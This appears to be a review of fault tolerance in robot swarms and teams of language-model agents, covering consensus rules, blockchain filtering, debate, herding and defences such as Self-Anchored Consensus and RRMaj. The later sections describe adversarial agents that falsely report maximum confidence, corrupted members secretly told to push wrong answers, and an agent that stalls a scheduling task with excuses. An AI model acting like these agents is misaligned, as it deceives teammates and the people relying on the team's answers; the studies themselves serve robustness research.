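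Zealots with 60 or more connections did much more damage than the same number of zealots with eight. In very uneven networks, Njougouo and colleagues' equations predict that highly connected zealots can convert an entire voter-model group to B. Even under the local majority rule, some healthy members then support B, though most still choose A. Knowing the share of faulty members therefore tells one little about a network unless one also knows where they are.

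Listening to many neighbours takes more communication, so a designer might want only some members to do it. *Collective Robustness of Heterogeneous Decision-Makers Against Stubborn Individuals* (Antonic, Zakir and colleagues, 2024) analysed groups in which some members read one message per step and copied it, while the others read eight and followed the majority. Zealots either all supported the worse option or were divided between the two, and the group had to reach 70% agreement.

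More majority-rule members meant fewer deadlocks, and the first few helped most. When members switched opinions directly, adding more stopped helping once about 80% used the majority rule. The remaining 15% to 20% could copy a single message without making the group's decisions worse on average. With 20% doing so, members read an average of 6.6 messages per step instead of eight.

Cross-inhibition helped groups whose members read one message at a time, but when members followed the majority of eight messages, switching opinions directly gave better decisions with fewer resources. The majority already filters out most isolated opinions, so passing through an undecided state mainly adds delay. Antonic and colleagues derived these results from equations for very large groups that start almost evenly split, and have not tested them on robots.

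### Excluding Byzantine robots

A swarm can try to exclude a faulty robot instead of diluting its influence. This requires a shared record that no single robot can alter. *Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2018) used a blockchain, a record that every robot stores and extends by solving computational puzzles. A program on the blockchain (a smart contract) collected the robots' votes and applied the copying rule for them.

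In simulation, 20 robots had to decide whether a tiled floor was mostly black or mostly white. The floor was 66% white, and up to nine Byzantine robots always voted black. Without the blockchain, only a few Byzantine robots were enough to reduce the chance of a correct decision to below one half, under both the voter model and the majority rule. Each robot considered only two neighbours' opinions at a time, and the swarm started evenly split, so there was no initial majority for the majority rule to reinforce. The experimenters stopped each run as soon as all the healthy robots agreed. In runs that continued past that point, the swarm always ended up on black, as the voter model with one-sided zealots predicts.

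The smart contract excluded Byzantine robots in three steps:

1. It drew two recorded opinions at random for each robot, applied the copying rule and stored the result as that robot's new opinion.
2. It compared the robot's next votes with the stored opinion.
3. If they differed, it blacklisted the robot and ignored its votes for the rest of the run.

If a robot stuck on black voted black after the contract had assigned it white, the contract blacklisted it. Healthy robots always voted as assigned, so the contract never blacklisted one by mistake. With this check, the swarm's chance of a correct decision stayed above one half for almost every number of Byzantine robots.

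The check detects only robots that disobey the copying rule, so it can miss robots that are wrong. This happened under a third rule, direct comparison, in which a robot adopts a neighbour's opinion only if the neighbour reports a higher quality. The Byzantine robots always reported the maximum quality for black, so the contract never required them to change opinion. Their votes matched its records, and the blockchain gave little protection.

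*Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2020) later used a task with a numerical answer, in which 20 simulated robots estimated how much of a floor was white. The true share was 75%, and up to seven Byzantine robots always reported 0%. These were stuck members in this report's terms, and they were stuck at the worst possible value, since no other report is further from the truth.

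| Protocol | How it combines reports | Byzantine robots tolerated, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear consensus | Each robot averages its new reading with its neighbours' estimates | None: a single one added more than 10 points to the healthy robots' typical error |
| W-MSR | The same, after discarding up to two reports above its own reading and two below | About three (15%) |
| Smart contract | Averages all readings that are close to its current estimate | Seven (35%), the most tested |

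The contract in this study rejected individual readings but did not ban the robots that sent them. To submit a reading, a robot had to pay a deposit of 40 units of the blockchain's currency, which it earned by solving puzzles. After every 20 readings, the contract accepted those within 20 points of its current estimate and divided all the deposits among the robots that had sent the accepted readings. If it accepted 13 readings and rejected seven, it paid about 62 units for each accepted reading and nothing for the rejected ones. At the average rate of earning, a robot needed almost three minutes of puzzle-solving to pay for another reading.

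The deposit also prevented one robot from posing as many. When a single Byzantine robot created a new identity every second, linear consensus and W-MSR both failed. With the contract, new identities were useless because they had no money.

The contract's tolerance of seven Byzantine robots needs two qualifications. The contract accepted all of the first 20 readings because it had no estimate to compare them with. If seven of the 20 were 0% and the others averaged 75%, the first estimate would be 49%. The contract would then reject the false readings, but also any reading above 69% from a healthy robot, including the correct value of 75%. This probably helps explain why the average error reached about 20 points with seven Byzantine robots when the swarm stopped as soon as its estimate settled. The error measure also favoured the blockchain, because the experimenters took the answer from one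 randomly chosen robot, which could be Byzantine. A Byzantine robot still stores the blockchain's estimate, but under the other two protocols its answer is always 0%.

Filtering could reduce accuracy when healthy robots had good reason to disagree. In one test, all the black tiles were on one side of the floor, so a healthy robot could correctly report 0% or 100% for its own area. With no Byzantine robots present, linear consensus was the most accurate of the three protocols, because the other two discarded correct readings.

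With the blockchain, a vote in the 2018 study also took about 160 bytes, compared with two to four without it, and recording the vote caused delays. Wise, Hussein and El-Fiqi (2022), in *Developing Decentralised Resilience to Malicious Influence in Collective Perception Problem*, argue that blockchains are too demanding for the simple hardware of most swarms. They instead trained members to adjust how much weight they gave to each opinion they received, but this did not work significantly better than fixed weights. The fixed weights may already have limited the malicious members' influence, because a member's new estimate was 90% its old estimate and 10% the latest message.

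### Stability against responsiveness

A group that ignores a few stuck members may also ignore a few members that have noticed a change. Suppose 10 of 100 members are stuck on B, the other 90 support A, and B then becomes the correct answer. Under the voter model, support for A falls below half after about six rounds. Under the local majority rule with samples of seven, the group stays with A, because its members can't tell whether the ten support B because it is correct or because they are stuck.

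The same problem affects individual estimates. A member that gives its old estimate 90% of the weight needs seven opposing messages in a row to move from complete certainty to below 50%. The smart contract can get completely stuck on an old estimate. If its estimate is 75% white and every tile then changes colour, the true share becomes 25%. Correct readings are now 50 points from the estimate, so the contract rejects them as outliers. Strobel and colleagues suggest always accepting a minimum number of readings, even if they are outliers, but this would also let in some false ones.

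Reina and colleagues measured how long simulated swarms take to switch to the better of two options after starting in full agreement on the worse one. Swarms using the weighted voter model soon switched. Swarms using cross-inhibition switched quickly when one option was much better, but they rarely switched in a reasonable time when the options were similar in quality. More zealots, divided equally between the options, also made the switch faster because they kept the better option present in the swarm and weakened the majority for the worse one.

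Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025) extend this to swarms with biased information in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*. They treat stuck robots, corrupted messages and robots that check the environment for themselves as one process, in which a robot receives information that does not reflect its peers' opinions on a certain share of updates. The bias can favour either the better option or the worse one. They compared the weighted voter model with cross-inhibition using equations, simulations and 24 experiments with 50 Kilobots.

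Under the weighted voter model, even a 5% share of such updates could leave the swarm deadlocked or with a slim majority when the options were similar. Cross-inhibition produced a clear majority across a wide range of conditions, and generally did so faster, but the majority was sometimes for the worse option. As simulated swarms grew from 50 to 250 robots, decisions took about the same time under cross-inhibition but longer under the weighted voter model.

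A moderate share of outside information made cross-inhibition more accurate. When the share is small, a large swarm can stay on either option. Beyond a critical share, agreement on the worse option is no longer stable, so the swarm moves to the better one. Raising the share further only shrinks the majority. This suggests having robots occasionally check the environment themselves if the correct answer can change. Once all members agree on A and only copy one another, none will return to B, even if B becomes the better option.

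## Faulty members in teams of language models

Language models usually send reasons along with their answers, so a healthy member can check a claim before adopting it, whereas a robot that hears "black" from a neighbour can't tell why the neighbour thinks so. If a team-mate writes that 15% of 80 is 14, any member that redoes the multiplication can find the mistake, even if everyone else has accepted it. But a member with the right answer may also be persuaded to switch by a fluent argument for the wrong one, which can't happen when members vote without talking.

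Whether discussion helps a team therefore depends on two rates. Suppose that a team's majority would be right on a share x of questions without discussion. Discussion corrects a fraction c of its wrong majorities and corrupts a fraction m of its right ones. The team is then right on a share x(1 − m) + (1 − x)c of questions, which is an improvement only if

$$x < \frac{c}{c+m}.$$

If discussion corrects 30% of a team's wrong answers and turns 10% of its right answers wrong, it helps a team that would otherwise have been right less than 75% of the time and harms a team that would have been right more often than that.

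Some researchers study these effects by injecting a fault, for example by giving a member a false instruction or replacing its answer. Others record the mistakes that members make on their own. Injection lets researchers control how many members fail and how, but the results may underestimate the harm from natural errors, because the models that are supposed to catch a mistake are often prone to making it themselves.

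### How discussion changes the initial majority

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that arose naturally. Teams of three, five or seven open-weight models, such as Llama and Mistral, answered questions from six datasets. Members first answered alone. They then read one another's answers, explanations and stated confidence over up to four more rounds, and could revise their own answers. If they still disagreed at the end, a moderator usually chose the answer.

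| Share of all debates | Three members | Five members | Seven members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority corrected | 19.5% | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Wrong majority stayed wrong | 41.5% | 39.3% | 40.1% |
| Right majority stayed right | 35.6% | 34.8% | 33.8% |
| Right majority corrupted | 3.4% | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| Correct minority prevailed | 7.9% | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| Correct minority suppressed | 11.4% | 14.7% | 17.7% |

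The first four rows cover every debate, and the last two overlap with them. Discussion corrected about a third of the wrong majorities and overturned about a tenth of the right ones. The initial majority was right in 38% to 39% of debates and the final answer was right in 55% to 57%, so discussion improved these teams' accuracy overall.

Persuasion probably accounts for only part of that gain. The table has no row for debates that began without a majority, so these presumably count as wrong majorities. In 46% of debates, at least one member answered "unknown" at some point. On medical questions, the initial majority was wrong in 93% of debates and the final answer was right in 63%, but a correct minority was present at the start in only about 2%. Most of those corrections must therefore have come from members that found the answer during the debate.

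On ethical judgements, where each question had two options, discussion lowered the share of right answers from 70.5% to 61.5%. It corrected 11% of the wrong majorities but corrupted 17% of the right ones.

Larger teams were less likely to adopt a correct minority's answer. The minority lost 1.4 times for every win in teams of three, and seven times for every win in teams of seven. A lone correct member may face six opponents in a team of seven, compared with two in a team of three. But when Pitre and colleagues compared team sizes on the same questions, teams of seven failed about as often as teams of three. Access to evidence made much more difference than team size. On two sets of questions that required combining several facts, letting members retrieve source passages cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%.

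Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both successful and failed debates. But members persisted in a wrong reading of the question in 60% of failed debates and only 8% of successful ones. The true gap may be smaller, because the model that labelled the failed debates was given the outcome, while the one that labelled the successful debates was not.

### Reading other opinions before voting

Members can lose their independence without debate, by reading one another's opinions before they vote. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) asked the members of failed teams to vote on which part of their system had caused the failure. In the largest test, twelve agents ran a simulated trading firm. The experimenters injected one fault into each of 102 sessions, for example by having the news analyst invent a corporate scandal.

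Each member wrote a private assessment of its own work and that of the others. It then voted either immediately, after reading a summary of everyone's assessments, or after both reading the summary and questioning the other members. For comparison, a single outside model read the whole record and named a culprit.

| Model | Outside model | Vote after own assessment | Vote after reading all assessments | Vote after questioning others |
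|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9% | 85.3% | 36.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3% | 83.3% | 34.3% | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2% | 66.7% | 53.9% | 50.0% |

Independent voting was the most accurate method for all three models. With DeepSeek, sharing the assessments lowered accuracy by 49 percentage points, and the proportion of unanimous votes rose from zero to 55%.

The cause was a harmless oddity in a data feed, which reported financial results for quarters that had not happened yet. Most members mentioned this in their assessments. When they voted independently, they usually accused the component whose behaviour seemed most serious, which was nearly always the real culprit. Ballots could name several components, and after members read that their peers had flagged the analyst that used the odd data, they added that analyst to their ballots. The real culprit was often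 still on the ballot but no longer stood out in the count.

This is herding, although no member was stuck on one opinion as the zealots in robot swarms are. The members converged on an observation that was true but irrelevant. When they questioned one another, they were no longer unanimous, but they remained less accurate than when they had voted independently, because they picked up further suspicions from their peers.

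The large loss seems to depend on having such a distraction. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also used 121 natural failures from other teams, where sharing changed accuracy by −3.3 to +2.5 points, with no statistically significant effect. Even so, unanimous votes rose from 23–36% of cases to 57–73%. With GPT-OSS 120B, sharing increased the proportion of individual ballots that were exactly right from 20% to 36%, but the group's verdict hardly improved. Having better-informed members did little more than offset the loss of independence.

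### Injected mistakes and team structure

The effect of a faulty member also depends on who reads its messages. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, used two automatic methods, AutoTransform and AutoInject, to put mistakes into agents' responses. They tested six systems on four tasks and compared three structures:

- A passes its work to B, and B passes its work to C.
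- A and B talk in both directions, and so do B and C.
- A passes work to B and C, who also talk to each other.

The third structure, a hierarchy, was the most resilient. Faulty agents lowered its performance by 5.5%, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for the other two. Two-way conversation can't fully explain this, since the second structure has it too. The hierarchy may be more resilient because B and C can correct each other while their mistakes never reach A.

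Huang and colleagues also tested two defences. The Challenger lets every agent dispute the others' outputs, and the Inspector is an extra agent that reviews and corrects messages. At best, these recovered 96.4% of the errors that faulty agents made. Natural errors would probably be harder to catch, at least for an inspector that runs on the same model as the team and is prone to the same mistakes. An inspector is also one more agent that can fail, and it can rewrite the others' messages.

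Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, injected random failures. Members discussed a question for three rounds and then took a majority vote. In each round, every member had a probability p of giving a random answer, so a member could fail in one round and recover in the next. If F(p) is the team's accuracy at failure probability p, its resilience is

$$R=\frac{1}{F(0)}\int_0^1 F(p)\,dp .$$

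Zhou and colleagues measured F at six values of p from 0 to 1 and joined the points with straight lines. If random answers are never right, a single agent scores 0.5, because its accuracy falls steadily to zero as p rises to 1. A team that kept its full accuracy up to p = 0.8 and lost it all at p = 1 would score 0.9.

The table shows results for teams of Qwen2.5-32B members on hard competition mathematics. Each link is one-way and lets one member read another's answers.

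| Members | Links | Network centred on a hub, plain prompt | Random network, improved prompt | ResMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.490 | 0.785 | 0.813 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.531 | 0.752 | 0.806 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.546 | 0.838 | 0.849 |
| 20 | 60 | 0.558 | 0.845 | 0.853 |

ResMAS trains one language model to design the network, then uses another to rewrite each member's prompt. The rewriting draws on cases where neighbours helped a member correct a wrong answer or led it to abandon a correct one. The resulting networks have evenly spread links, and the prompts tell members to be wary of misleading information. Leaving out either step lowered resilience in every test.

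Voting without discussion may explain much of this resilience. Random answers to open-ended questions rarely coincide, so they are scattered failures, which a plurality vote tolerates easily. If ten members never talk, are always right when healthy and never give the same random answer, their vote scores about 0.82 by the binomial formula. That is close to what the best ten-member teams achieved, although real members also make mistakes of their own, which would lower the figure. The hub-centred teams scored little better than a single agent, so a poor design can lose most of the protection that voting provides. This may be because a random answer from a hub reaches many members at once, but these teams also had the plainest prompts, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

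More links generally made randomly designed teams more resilient. But in the ResMAS designs for mathematics, tripling the links made almost no difference, while doubling the number of members added about 0.04.

In both studies, hierarchies did better than at least some alternatives. Zhou and colleagues also found a hierarchical network more resilient than a centralised one in a case study where both networks had the same number of members, the same number of links and identical prompts.

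Some teams can't decide by vote because every member has to accept the result. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to schedule a meeting between a professor and several teaching assistants, each with a private calendar. Even with no injected fault, teams often failed. When GPT-5.4 agents exchanged private messages and kept each conversation separate, they succeeded in five of ten runs with three assistants and two of ten with seven. Some agents booked different times for the same meeting, and others kept exchanging messages without settling on a time.

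A shared group chat raised the success rate with three assistants to 90%. The experimenters then replaced one assistant with a faulty agent that answered promptly but always had an excuse. The success rate fell to zero, or to 30% when the professor's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. With five assistants, it fell from 60% to 10%, or from 80% to 50% with Claude. The task didn't specify how many people had to attend, so the professor's agent often cancelled or postponed the meeting. Allowing the meeting to go ahead without one person might have made the fault almost harmless.

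### Confidence and other evidence about an answer

*The Consensus Trap* proved that when most members support the same wrong answer, no fair count of answers alone can reliably correct the error. A method must use a signal that tends to accompany right answers and not wrong ones. If some members may be Byzantine, the signal must also be hard for them to fake.

Confidence is an obvious candidate. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, built a protocol that gives more influence to confident members:

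1. Each member produces an answer with a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. A member that sees a more confident neighbour adopts that neighbour's answer.
3. The team chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

The confidence estimates came from two methods. The simpler was to ask the model how confident it was. The other was to feed the model's internal activations to a small classifier trained on questions with known answers to predict whether a response is correct.

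In the main test, six of the seven members were "malicious". With the classifier and a fully connected team, the share of members with the right answer rose from 14.3% (one in seven) to 100%, both on school mathematics and on a test of whether models handle safe and unsafe requests properly. With stated confidence instead of the classifier, the share rose from 70% to 90% on mathematics, but only from 25.7% to 30% on the safety test.

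These malicious members were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo beside GPT-4o mini, that followed the protocol and did not try to mislead anyone. Zheng and colleagues chose ten questions per task that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one wrong. The errors were therefore natural, but this selection made them unusually frequent. The result doesn't break the classical limit of fewer than one third Byzantine members, because that limit applies to members that may send conflicting messages.

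In the mathematics test with stated confidence, most members answered correctly. If 70% of the seven answers were right and the stronger member never erred, each weaker member was right about 65% of the time. If the members erred independently, a plain majority vote among the seven would be right on about 88% of questions, compared with nine out of ten for the protocol.

The classifier results are better evidence that one correct member can prevail over six wrong ones. Like learned voting weights, the classifier gets its extra information from feedback on past outcomes, but it evaluates each answer instead of each member's record. It can fail on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on. It also requires access to each model's activations, and a Byzantine member could send false ones.

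Lee and colleagues tested the stated-confidence protocol with members that lie about their confidence. These adversarial members gave poor answers and always reported a confidence of 1.0, which no honest member could exceed. On a set of competition problems from 2025, one such member in a fully connected team of seven reduced every member's accuracy to zero.

Their own protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores what senders report about themselves. In each of six rounds, a member does the following:

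1. It uses its own model to score every answer that it receives, and its own answer too.
2. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own.
3. It reads the remaining answers with their scores and writes a new answer, or keeps its old one.

F is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any reliable member may have. The filtering resembles W-MSR, which discards extreme readings in robot swarms, but it filters by judged quality instead of by how far a number is from the receiver's own.

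The network must also have enough links to survive the filtering. Lee and colleagues require it to be (F + 1)-robust, which means that for any two separate groups of members, at least one group contains someone with at least F + 1 neighbours outside that group. Even if every member discards F messages, at least one of the two groups still receives outside answers, so the team can't split into groups that ignore one another. A fully connected team of seven meets the condition for F = 3 but not for F = 4, so for a team of that size the protocol's conditions cover only a faulty minority.

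The table shows how often the final majority was right in fully connected teams of seven. Each team had four strong members. In the first three tests, the other three were two weaker honest members and one adversarial member. In the last test, all three were adversarial.

| Test | Strong members | Stated confidence | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | GPT-4o mini | 43.0% | 80.0% |
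| Common-sense questions | GPT-5 | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 competition | Qwen3-4B Thinking | 0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT 2025 competition | GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.0% | 93.3% |

The attack targeted stated confidence, so the comparison favours a protocol that ignores confidence. The adversarial members also only repeated a weaker model's answers, without trying to write convincing arguments.

In the last test, the team would have done better not to discuss the problems at all. The four strong members were right on every problem before they talked, so a plain vote would have beaten the three adversarial members four to three each time. After six rounds of filtered discussion, the majority was right only 93.3% of the time, though the protocol did prevent most of the damage that discussion can do.

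It guarantees that every answer left after filtering scores at least as high, in the receiver's own judgement, as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable member. High scores do not ensure that the answers are correct, so the guarantee is worth little if the receiver's judgement is poor. Lee and colleagues point out that an overconfident member may give low scores to its neighbours' correct answers and keep its own wrong one.

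Stated confidence can mislead even when no agent lies. In the natural debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, average confidence rose by 10.5 points when the team's final answer was wrong and by 5.5 when it was right. By the last round, average confidence was 89 out of 100 for teams that ended up wrong and 93 for those that ended up right. A protocol that follows the most confident member would therefore have little basis for telling right answers from wrong ones.

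### Writing one answer together

*The Consensus Trap* presents a method called RRMaj, which uses the members' reasoning as the extra information. Members take turns writing one shared solution, with at most 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, per turn. If the task is to track who holds which ball after a series of swaps, and a corrupted member writes that Alice still has the red one, the next healthy member can point out that Alice has just swapped with Bob. Everyone after it then continues from the corrected text. RRMaj produces five such solutions and takes a vote on their final answers.

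It needs no information about which members are healthy. What matters is how much each turn changes the shared text. Let H be the smallest expected improvement from a healthy member's turn, and D the largest expected damage from a corrupted member's turn. If a fraction f of the members is corrupted, a full cycle of turns improves the text on average whenever

$$f<\frac{H}{H+D}.$$

A team of five can therefore tolerate three corrupted members if 2H is greater than 3D. If healthy turns help more than corrupted ones hurt, the tolerable share of corrupted members is above one half.

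To see whether this happens, the experimenters paused the writing after each turn on 32 algebra questions and measured the log-odds that an uncorrupted copy of the model gave the correct option over the false target. In cycles with three corrupted members, a healthy turn raised the log-odds by 0.352 on average and a corrupted turn lowered them by 0.047. The net gain per cycle was 2 × 0.352 − 3 × 0.047, or about 0.56, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. These results support the explanation, but they do not establish a limit for f because they are averages and the condition uses worst cases.

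The main experiments gave corrupted members a private note recommending one wrong answer. The table compares a plain vote of five members with RRMaj.

| Model and task | Two corrupted | Three corrupted | Four corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, shuffled objects | 93.0% → 94.5% | 0.8% → 89.1% | 0.0% → 65.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, algebra | 77.8% → 79.0% | 11.1% → 68.5% | 3.7% → 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, algebra | 81.2% → 64.1% | 17.2% → 54.7% | 9.4% → 35.9% |
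| Mistral Small 3.1, shuffled objects | 86.7% → 88.3% | 71.9% → 73.4% | 48.4% → 43.8% |

Across five models and six tasks, RRMaj beat the vote by an average of 25.1 points when three or four members were corrupted. With one or two corrupted members, the average difference was only 0.1 points, but some losses were large. Qwen2.5-Coder lost 17.1 points on algebra with two corrupted members, probably because RRMaj gave those members a chance to spoil a solution, whereas in a vote the healthy majority would have outvoted them.

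The timing of the exchange also matters. In an ordinary debate, all five members wrote complete answers, read one another's and then revised their own. Debate beat a plain vote by only 4.0 points when a majority of members were corrupted, and did 5.2 points worse when a minority were. RRMaj beat debate by 21.1 points with a corrupted majority and 5.3 with a corrupted minority, using half the output limit. In one test on fast hardware, RRMaj took about 10% longer than a plain vote.

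Producing more shared solutions helps only if most of them are right, as Condorcet's theorem suggests. In a test with Llama-4-Scout and more forceful instructions, increasing the number of shared solutions from one to 40 raised average accuracy when three members were corrupted but lowered it when four were.

The injected fault was fairly mild in that a good correction could also influence a corrupted member, which had an instruction to favour a wrong answer but otherwise continued the shared text like any other copy of the model. A Byzantine member could ignore the correction, invent a plausible objection or, because any member can end the text, finish the solution with a wrong answer on its turn. *The Consensus Trap* did not test members that adapt in this way.

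Natural errors could also defeat the method. The gain came from healthy members recognising mistakes on tasks where anyone can check a step. If all five members misread the question in the same way or rely on the same false document, none of them will write the correction, H is no longer positive, and each member repeats the error when its turn comes.
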